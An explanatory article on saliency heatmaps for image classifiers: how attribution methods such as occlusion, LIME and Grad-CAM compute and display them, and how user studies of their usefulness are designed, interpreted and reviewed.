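# User studies of saliency heatmaps for image classifiers: how to run them, how to judge them and what they found

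## How saliency heatmaps are made and what they show

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on a photograph or scan that marks the regions that most influenced an image classifier's prediction. Researchers compute these overlays with algorithms called attribution methods. In a user study of heatmaps, some participants see a prediction with its heatmap, while others see something else for comparison, often the same prediction without a heatmap. The researchers then measure how well each group does at a task such as spotting the classifier's mistakes. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 such studies from 52 publications. Judging these studies requires knowing what goes into a heatmap, because participants can't use information that it doesn't contain.

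### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes the pixel values of one image and returns a number for every label in its repertoire. In the convolutional networks that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the image passes through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The last layer produces a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

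$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is its confidence score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example in which Google's Inception network classified a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network wrongly predicted "electric guitar", with a confidence score of 0.32. The next two labels were "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21).

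Those three numbers don't show which part of the picture produced them, and a heatmap is meant to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, state the aim as ranking the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a given class. The guitar picture therefore has one heatmap for "electric guitar" and another for "Labrador", and researchers running a study must choose which of them to show participants. The ranking describes what influences the classifier, which may differ from what a person finds important in the picture. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the guitar could still be accurate if the classifier ignores guitars.

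"Influence" still needs a definition, and attribution methods differ mainly in the one they adopt.

### Occlusion

The most literal definition is to cover part of the image and see what happens to the score. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier again at every position and recorded the probability of the correct class. As a formula, the heat at position $p$ is the drop

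$$H_c(p) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_p)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x_p$ is the same image with the patch at $p$, and $S_c$ can be the raw score or, as in their experiment, the probability. One of their test images had a Pomeranian and a ball in it. Covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall steeply, and with the face hidden and the ball still in view the top label became "tennis ball". On a photograph of a car, the classifier depended most on the wheel, although the strongest response in the network's fifth layer came from lettering on the bodywork.

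Occlusion works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs. It is slow because moving a 32-pixel patch in steps of 8 pixels over an image 224 pixels square takes 625 extra runs of the classifier. It can also miss regions that the classifier uses. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", covering one of them changes the output little, so the heatmap shows low importance for both.

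### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, hides many regions at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. The algorithm first cuts the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then draws random strings of ones and zeros, $z'$, in which a one keeps a superpixel visible and a zero greys it out. Each string yields an altered image $z$, and the classifier returns a probability $f(z)$ for the class in question. Finally the algorithm fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to these results by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

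$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance between images and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weighting falls off with distance, so altered images close to the original count for more. The explanation uses at most $K$ superpixels, which keeps it short. For the guitar picture, $K$ was 10, and the display kept the superpixels with positive weight and greyed out the rest. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard.

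In a made-up image with two superpixels, a guitar's neck and its body, a classifier might give "guitar" 0.7 with both visible, 0.6 with only the neck, 0.1 with only the body and 0 with neither. Weights of 0.6 for the neck and 0.1 for the body reproduce all four scores exactly. If the classifier instead gave 0.7 with both parts visible and 0 otherwise, no pair of weights would reproduce its scores. An unweighted fit would give each part a weight of about 0.23, so the viewer would see two mildly important regions, although neither raises the score without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

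Another concern is that LIME samples at random, so its maps can differ between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations carry several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Study participants normally see one map from one run, with no indication of how much a second run would differ.

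### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the classifier's internal values, unlike occlusion and LIME, which use only its inputs and outputs. By 2024, Müller put Grad-CAM's citations at more than 20,000. A convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of feature maps, one per filter. Each map is a small grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its filters respond to things like object parts while its grid still preserves position.

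The first step computes gradients. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$, the gradient $g_{ij}^k$ is the rate at which the raw class score $y^c$ would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging over the $Z$ cells of a map gives that map a single weight:

$$g_{ij}^k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k}{Z}$$

The second step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up cell by cell, and keeps the positive part:

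$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they want only the evidence in favour of the class, and they expect negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. On VGG and AlexNet, two widely used convolutional networks, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. The method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues report that its maps are very similar to those from occlusion but take orders of magnitude less computation.

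An example small enough to work by hand has two 2×2 feature maps, [[4, 0], [2, 0]] and [[0, 5], [5, 0]]. The gradients for the first map are [[0.8, 0.4], [0.6, 0.2]], which average 0.5. The gradients for the second map are all −0.2.

| Cell | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −0.2 | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
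| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], and its three zeros have different causes. At the bottom right, neither filter responded. At the top right, the evidence counted against the class, so ReLU set the negative sum to zero. The bottom left had the most filter activity of any cell, but the first filter's response counted for the class and the second's counted against it, and the two cancelled out. A viewer would mistake that cell for empty background. If someone altered the image so that only the second filter stopped responding there, the cell's sum would rise from 0 to 1, and the class would gain support from a place the heatmap had shown as blank.

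The cancellation depends on averaging the gradients. If each cell's own gradient were used instead, the bottom left would come to 2 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is positive, so the corner would show faint colour.

### Gradients, conserved scores and masks

Several other methods recur in the user studies.

Gradient saliency, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, colours each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to the pixel would change the score. It can miss a feature that raised the score if more of that feature would not raise it further, because the derivative is then zero.

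*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which deals with this by starting from a baseline image, usually black. The method averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. The resulting values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that changing the baseline changes the map for the same prediction.

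SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. It does this because raw gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 copies changed them little.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays constant. Each pixel's share is positive if it counts as evidence for the class and negative if it counts as evidence against it.

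Extremal perturbation starts with a fixed area, say 10 per cent of the image. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) search for the mask of that size that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred. They then look for the smallest area that still reaches a chosen score.

All of these methods were developed mainly for convolutional networks. Vision transformers, a newer architecture that uses attention weights to relate image patches to one another, have their own methods, such as rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe several of these and test ten methods on four model architectures. No prediction has a single correct heatmap. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict,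 I Do Not Understand* that different methods typically produce different heatmaps and may highlight different regions. The results of a user study of Grad-CAM should therefore be generalized to other heatmaps only with some caution.

### From numbers to a picture

An attribution method produces an array of numbers, which someone then has to turn into an image. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, point out that people see only the image, and that naive visualizations may fail to reflect the numbers and can sometimes mislead.

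The same colour can mean different things in different heatmaps. In one figure of Selvaraju and colleagues, evidence for the class is red in the Grad-CAM panels but blue in the occlusion panels. The colours are reversed because an occlusion map often plots the score that remains while the patch covers a region, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains, so the important places have low values. For methods with signed output, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it, on a scale centred on zero. Other displays take absolute values, which makes the two kinds of evidence look alike. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs,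 possibly because a dark ball on a light ground and a light ball on a dark ground produce gradients of opposite sign.

Scaling matters as much. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that a map can look almost entirely black without a cap on these outliers (they suggest the 99th percentile). If the software also scales each map to its own maximum, the map [[2, 0], [0, 0]] from the worked example looks the same as [[0.02, 0], [0, 0]], so a viewer can't tell strong evidence from almost none.

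Enlarging a coarse heatmap to the size of the photograph blurs it. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation between cells turns the blocks into soft blobs. The resulting smooth edges don't make the map more precise. In the two-by-two example, interpolation would spread some of the heat from the top left into the cancelled bottom-left corner, which would appear slightly warm for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

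Applying a threshold reduces a heatmap's gradations to two values, relevant or not relevant. Selvaraju and colleagues use a threshold of 15 per cent of the maximum intensity to draw a box around an object. Müller shows the Grad-CAM result for a picture of a lighthouse first as a full heatmap and then as only the most relevant 5 per cent of the image. The full heatmap has a wide warm zone with a hot centre, whereas the thresholded version has a few hard-edged pieces and doesn't show which areas fell just below the threshold. An outline around the region also omits this information, but it leaves the pixels inside uncovered.

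The overlay also affects how much of the photograph is visible. Strong colour can hide texture that a viewer needs to inspect. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) instead uses the attributions as a soft window that keeps the important pixels visible. Some displays multiply the map by the image, which sharpens the result, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. If black is encoded as zero, this method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier relied only on the ball. The picture shown may also differ from what the classifier received. Fong and colleagues black out the masked area in their figures for clarity, but the network received a blurred version.

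### Where, but not what

Even if the method is sound and the display accurate, a heatmap shows only which pixels moved the score, not which property of those pixels the classifier responded to. A hot patch on a dog's head could mean that the classifier responds to the shape of the ears, the fur texture or a collar at the edge of the patch. Müller treats this as a limit of saliency maps in general.

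Selvaraju and colleagues found that their method, Grad-CAM, easily located the cat in one of their pictures, but the map was too coarse to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied it by a finer gradient-based map, which brought out stripes, pointed ears and eyes. This narrows the possible explanations, but the viewer still has to infer which of those features mattered and how.

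The meaning of a highlighted region also depends on which question the map was made to answer. Elisha and colleagues distinguish between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Highlighted fur may matter a great deal for telling two breeds apart but be irrelevant to telling dogs from cats. The map doesn't show which question it was made to answer, so a viewer with a different question in mind can misread an accurate map.

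### The hope behind the maps

People who build attribution methods expect that a person who sees the evidence behind a prediction can catch errors. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users usually know something about the subject and can accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. Bach and colleagues expect a human expert to verify a classification intuitively from its heatmap. In their paper on Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a medical imaging network could show the doctor which part of the scan led to its recommendation, so that the doctor could compensate for the network's weaknesses.

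The idea is reasonable, and for some errors it looks almost certain to work. If the label is "wolf" and the heatmap highlights the snow (the case that Ribeiro and colleagues built on purpose, with huskies as the other class), anyone can see that something is wrong. The guitar example is harder because the label was wrong but the map highlighted the fretboard, a sensible place to look for a guitar of either kind. Ribeiro and colleagues count this as a success, because it shows that the classifier was not behaving unreasonably and so increases trust in it. But added trust is the wrong effect for someone who has to decide whether "electric guitar" is correct. When a prediction is wrong, a plausible heatmap may be as likely to lead viewers to accept it as to reject it.

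Inspecting the maps cannot show which of the two happens. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare against, so they looked through 200 images and judged, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object. That standard favors maps that look right to a person, and Colin and colleagues warn that a person's agreement with the highlighted evidence does not show that the classifier used it. Automatic scores do not involve a viewer, and according to Müller they typically diverge from user study results. The remaining option is to give people the same predictions with and without heatmaps and count how often they answer correctly. In the experiments Müller reviewed, heatmaps sometimes improved performance but quite often made no difference, and in some cases people did worse with them.

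## Choosing what participants are asked to do

Whether a heatmap helps depends on what the viewer is trying to do. A radiologist reading a scan, an engineer deciding whether to release a classifier and a birdwatcher learning to tell gulls apart need different things from a heatmap. Study designers first have to decide which of these people the participants stand in for, because that determines what counts as a correct answer.

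### One photograph, six questions

A classifier might label a photograph of a ring-billed gull on a harbour post "herring gull", with a confidence score of 0.71. The heatmap for that label might highlight the bird's bill and, more strongly, the post.

In a rating task, the researcher asks participants how clear the map is or how much it makes them trust the classifier, and no answer is wrong. The task corresponds to the real decision of choosing a display that people will be willing to use.

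In a verification task, participants see the label and judge whether it is correct. Here the right answer is "no". This task matches the work of anyone who accepts or rejects a classifier's outputs one at a time, such as a volunteer checking sightings logged by a bird app.

In forward prediction, participants see an image without the classifier's label and predict what that label will be. If the classifier mislabels a ring-billed gull as a herring gull, the correct answer is "herring gull", because the researcher compares answers with the classifier's output. A participant who knows gulls well and answers "ring-billed gull" has identified the bird correctly but is marked wrong. The task is a proxy for knowing where a system will go wrong before relying on it.

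In a fault-finding task, participants judge whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, or whether they would recommend releasing it, as a developer or buyer might have to. The researcher has to know the right answer beforehand, and the surest way is to plant the fault. For instance, the researcher can train the classifier on pictures in which every herring gull stands on a post. The post then becomes a spurious cue, and a hot patch on it reveals that the classifier is using it.

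In classification with AI help, participants name the bird's species, with the label and heatmap as advice. The right answer is "ring-billed gull", and the usual measure is team accuracy. A radiologist who has to sign the report does this kind of task. It can be much harder than verification, because someone choosing among two hundred species may correctly reject "herring gull" and still have no idea what the bird is.

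In a category-learning task, participants study labelled photographs of gulls with heatmaps that show where to look. Later, they name the species in new photographs without a heatmap or a classifier. Those who learned to check the bill, where an adult ring-billed gull has a black band, will do well.

The same map is more useful for some of these tasks than for others. The highlighted post is what someone looking for faults in the classifier needs to see. It also gives someone verifying the label a reason for suspicion, but a classifier that relies on posts can still be right about a particular gull. The post only distracts someone trying to name the species.

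### The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper

The paper that introduced Grad-CAM reports two experiments with people, and many later papers copied their format. Neither experiment quite matches any of the six tasks.

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of annotated pictures, and made a separate map for each kind. Then 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, said which of the two objects each map depicted. The maps came from four methods. Two were Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, which use gradients to draw fine detail, and the other two multiplied each of these by a Grad-CAM map. Each method received 810 answers, nine for each of 90 image–category pairs.

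Workers named the right object 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM (the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation), 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation alone and 53.33 per cent with Deconvolution alone. In a shorter version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues specify that workers chose between the two categories present in the photograph, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The reported improvement of 16.79 points over Guided Backpropagation therefore starts slightly below chance and ends 11 points above it. If workers either recognised the object or guessed, they recognised it in only about 22 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM.

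The experiment is reasonable evidence that multiplying by Grad-CAM makes the maps for different classes easier to tell apart. It isn't evidence that the maps help anyone judge a classifier, because the workers never judged a prediction. The correct answer was the class for which the researchers had requested the map, so a careful hand-drawn outline of the object would probably have beaten all four methods. Müller considers tests with such restricted views of an image suitable for detecting subtle differences in map quality, but thinks they bear little resemblance to how people would really use heatmaps.

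The second experiment is closer to a practical decision. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers to compare two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, whose mean average precision (a standard accuracy measure) on PASCAL VOC was 69.20 and 79.09 respectively. Workers saw the predicted label with one map from each network, and rated one network against the other from "clearly less reliable" (−2) to "clearly more reliable" (+2). The researchers used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, and varied which network came first. VGG-16 scored +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

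Keeping the labels identical was good design because it meant the preference for VGG-16 must have come from the maps. Without them, the workers would have had no basis for preferring either model, and the score should have averaged about zero. Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the preference, though, and adding Grad-CAM raised the score by 0.27 points.

Because every prediction was correct, the experiment can't show that people would recognise a wrong one. It also compared only one pair of networks. VGG-16 may produce tidier maps for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and workers who simply liked tidy maps would have given it the same scores. Ruling this out would take several pairs of networks, including some in which the less accurate network has the tidier maps.

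Later papers also reported on "trust" but gave participants an easier task. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a modified version of Grad-CAM, showed 13 people maps from both versions for 250 images and had them pick the one that best described the object in the picture. The new version scored 109.69 and the old one 56.08, with about a third of the images counted as ties. The paper interprets this as greater trust in the underlying network. *SS-CAM* (2020) drew a similar conclusion from ten people choosing among six maps. If a classifier relied on harbour posts to identify a gull, a map that correctly highlighted the posts would lose in this task to one that wrongly highlighted the gull.

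### Why ratings don't stand in for performance

If people performed best with the explanations they liked best, researchers could rely on ratings, which are easy to collect. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right on 75 per cent of them. Neither of the two kinds of explanation they used was a heatmap. One showed four plates of food that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

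In one experiment, 183 people did forward prediction: they saw the meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and said what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, in separate blocks of 12 meals.

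| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Forward prediction: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Forward prediction: share preferring it | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: share preferring it | 37% | 63% |

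When people made their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them than with the other display. A designer who chose a display by asking users would therefore have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

The preference also reversed between the two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues call forward prediction a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decision that matters, and they suspect that it changes how much attention people pay. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can decide about a meal after only a glance at the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same meal decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as in the forward prediction experiment. This fits the researchers' account, because talking through each decision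 may have made people examine the explanations. Asking participants to think aloud in a heatmap study could therefore change the results.

Each block contained only three AI errors, so the gap between 63 and 48 per cent is based on three questions per person for each kind of explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results. Ratings were not always misleading, since explanations raised both trust (from 3.17 to 3.56) and accuracy (from 68 to 74 per cent) compared with recommendations alone. But the experiments show that trust and accuracy do not always move together. Müller likewise concludes from the literature that heatmaps often increased people's reported trust in the AI without improving what people and AI achieved together.

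I would not conclude from this that forward prediction is a bad task.

Müller points out that testing whether participants understand what a classifier will do is informative about how useful heatmaps are to developers and to people who evaluate the safety of vision systems, because understanding this is their job. The test is a proxy only for people whose job is something else.

### Rating studies in 2026

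Researchers still use ratings to evaluate heatmaps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient saliency maps for 20 images. Ten images came from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ten from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each image, the students rated maps from three networks without knowing which network had produced which map. The first network had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. The third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps.

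On a five-point scale, participants' average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. For the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification", the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 per cent chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible.

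The students gave higher trust ratings to the less accurate network. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network was right 90.9 per cent of the time and the smoothed one 80.8 per cent, so the smoothed network made roughly twice as many mistakes. The gap on the clothing pictures was about as large. The smoothed network resists attack far better, with 53.9 per cent accuracy against the ordinary network's 4.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network, so the extra trust might be justified where attacks are likely. But the students could not tell from the maps how accurate or how resistant to attack either network was. One of their comments praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which suggests that they were judging resemblance to the object.

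Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, asked a more precise question about heatmaps for CLIP. This model matches images with text, so a researcher can request a heatmap for any phrase. In the summer of 2025, 33 participants, most of them with a basic knowledge of art history, looked at seven artworks. They marked the regions they considered relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven heatmaps by how well these reflected their markings. Maps from CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest on average, while those from Grad-CAM and two related methods ranked near the bottom.

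Having people mark the image first gives the ranking a clear meaning, which "trust" lacks. Schneider also measured how much participants agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, but it was low for "lustful", so an average ranking for that term would reflect very few participants' opinions.

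Even so, the ranking measures agreement with the participants, who were sometimes mistaken. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many of them marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary, and a map that highlighted the same women would have matched their markings. The model can also lack a concept. Maps for "thief" in a crucifixion scene were inconsistent, and Schneider suspects that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief. If so, a diffuse map could accurately reflect the model, even though participants would have good reason to rank it last.

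### What Müller's review counted

Müller's review collected studies that measured performance rather than ratings. Müller searched Google Scholar, Web of Science, the ACM Digital Library and PSYNDEX, a psychology database, in February 2024 and followed up citations by hand. A study qualified if it used heatmaps computed from a real neural network on real images, measured an outcome such as accuracy, speed or agreement with the AI, and had a comparison condition. Müller excluded studies that simulated the AI, which rules out designs like that of Buçinca and colleagues, and studies that measured only trust, preference or perceived clarity.

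The review set no minimum standard of quality and accepted studies with small samples or missing statistics as long as a reader could understand what participants had done. Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of human performance. About half of the 52 publications were papers about a new technique with a user study added, and their authors have an interest in the outcome.

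Müller divided the tasks by whether they direct participants' attention to the AI or to the image. In 54.4 per cent of the studies participants judged the AI, for instance by predicting its output or reporting a bias. In 39.7 per cent they judged the image, for instance by naming a bird, and in the remaining 5.9 per cent they did both. Benefits were more common in the tasks about the AI.

Tasks about the image and tasks about the AI are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Asking whether a cropped picture matches the words "herring gull" counts as a task about the image, while asking whether to accept the classifier's label "herring gull" counts as a task about the AI. Müller acknowledges that such pairs have the same structure. The same instructions can also require different things of participants. To predict the classifier's output, they may need to spot a bias in one study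 and understand why the classifier confuses two similar species in another. A reader comparing results across studies needs to check what participants had to work out, as well as what the task was called.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with a no-explanation baseline. Müller found some benefit in 26 of them (55.3 per cent), some null effect in 33 (70.2 per cent) and some harm in 14 (29.8 per cent). These counts add up to more than 47 because a study can have several kinds of result. For example, a study would count in all three groups if heatmaps improved participants' accuracy on the classifier's wrong predictions, reduced it on the right ones and left response times unchanged.

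All but 14 of the 47 studies reported a null effect, so at least 12 of the 26 studies that found a benefit also found no difference on some measure or in some condition. At most 40 studies found a benefit or a cost, so at least 7 found neither.

None of the percentages measures the size of an effect. A study enters the "benefit" column whether accuracy rose by 2 points or by 30, and whether it tested 20 people or 1,000. Studies with many conditions have more chances to enter every column, and a small study may report a null result only because it couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Müller warns against overinterpreting the percentages for these reasons. They don't mean that a heatmap has a 55 per cent chance of helping, or that benefits outweigh costs by 26 to 14. The collection contains nothing published after early 2024, and Müller expected it to go out of date within months or years.

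### Matching the task to the purpose

The table lists a suitable task for each purpose. The last column gives the conclusion that a better result with heatmaps would support, assuming a fair comparison condition and enough participants.

| Purpose | Task | What a better result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a display that people will want to use | Rating or ranking maps | People prefer this map; their decisions may be no better |
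| Check that maps for different classes look different | Naming the class from the map | The map is specific to its class; it may still be no help in judging predictions |
| Accept or reject individual outputs | Verification, with both right and wrong predictions | People separate right predictions from wrong ones more accurately |
| Know in advance how a classifier will behave | Forward prediction on new images | People can anticipate this classifier when they study its maps; they may not do so during other work |
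| Decide whether to release or repair a classifier | Fault-finding, with both faulty and sound classifiers | People detect this kind of fault; other kinds need their own test |
| Make correct decisions about images | Classification with AI help | Team accuracy rises for similar users, images and classifiers |
| Train people to work unaided | Category learning, tested without heatmaps | People have learned a distinction that they can apply on their own |

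## Choosing images, classifier and participants, and analysing the answers

After settling on a task, researchers still have to choose the images, the classifier and the participants, and these choices can change the result even if the heatmaps stay the same. In an invented example, a team wants to know whether heatmaps help volunteers check the labels that a bird app gives to photographs. One group sees each photograph with the app's label, and another group also sees a heatmap. Without heatmaps, people accept 80 per cent of the right labels and 45 per cent of the wrong ones. With heatmaps, they accept 90 per cent of the right labels and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

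### Which images

Most studies use easy pictures. Müller found that 69.1 per cent of the 68 studies used images from general collections such as ImageNet. Another 17.6 per cent used classes that people easily confuse, such as similar bird species, and 11.8 per cent used specialist images, mostly medical scans.

Everyday objects suit online participants because anyone can say whether a picture shows a toaster, but for the same reason a heatmap has little to add. Participants have more room to improve with birds and dogs, but similar species often differ in a detail within one region, so the maps for both labels may highlight the same head. A scene such as a kitchen is recognisable from the way its many objects fit together. Müller describes an experiment in which people could use highlighted fragments more easily when a single object defined the class than when relations between objects or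 the overall layout did. A result from a study of birds may therefore not hold for an app that recognises rooms.

Adversarial images contain small alterations that mislead the classifier, so researchers can use them to study errors on pictures that people find easy. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave 320 lay participants a verification task with both ordinary and adversarial images. They needed a fairly strong attack, because the classifier usually recovered the right answer when weakly altered images were saved as JPEG files. Researchers using adversarial images should therefore rerun the classifier on the exact files that participants will see. They should also report the results for these images separately, because a classifier's ordinary mistakes have other causes.

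Researchers also need to check ordinary images. Nguyen and colleagues dropped 71 photographs of dogs that the classifier had labelled as something other than a dog, because people can reject such labels without an explanation. Doubtful official labels are a harder problem. In one of their image sets, participants who saw example-based explanations got some images wrong, and about 63 per cent of those images had debatable official labels.

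With synthetic images, researchers can plant a cue and know where it is. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs is moved inwards or outwards. Where the leg position was ambiguous, they made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They changed one property at a time to see what the trained network relied on. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of predictions and changing the colour flipped 7.1 per cent. Changing the background, which was unrelated to the class, flipped 2.6 per cent, though in no consistent direction. Without this check, researchers might mark participants wrong for missing a cue that the classifier barely used.

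A planted cue also has to be neither obvious nor invisible. *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that with a simple display of examples, 43 per cent of 30 participants found a colour cue and 47 per cent found a rotation cue. A better explanation could therefore still raise these rates. But colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, and Sixt and colleagues chose such overlapping properties to challenge heatmaps, so a failure of heatmaps on these images would partly reflect that choice.

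### How many of the predictions are wrong

In the bird study, heatmaps raise acceptance of right labels by 10 points and of wrong labels by 15 points. Their effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on what share of the labels the team chooses to make wrong.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| 40% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
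| 50% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| 67% | 63.3% | 56.7% |

Without heatmaps, people accept 80 per cent of correct labels and reject 55 per cent of wrong ones. If one label in ten is wrong, their accuracy is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 55 = 77.5 per cent. With heatmaps, they accept 90 per cent of correct labels and reject 40 per cent of wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 per cent. The team could report this gain of 7.5 points or, by making half the labels wrong, a loss of 2.5 points from the same behaviour. With one label in ten wrong, a volunteer who accepted every label without looking would score 90 per cent, more than either group.

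The choice makes a large difference in published results too. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, half of them misclassified, Nguyen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.17 per cent with confidence scores alone and 73.88 per cent with Grad-CAM added. When they reweighted the same answers to match how often each kind of image occurs in ImageNet, the figures became 84.79 and 88.77 per cent, so the gain from Grad-CAM grew from less than one point to about four. The reweighting also gave more influence to images on which the classifier was confident, so the share of errors doesn't account for all of the change. Their headline accuracies include the adversarial images and are based on a set in which two-thirds of the predictions were wrong, compared with the classifier's usual error rate of about 27 per cent on ImageNet.

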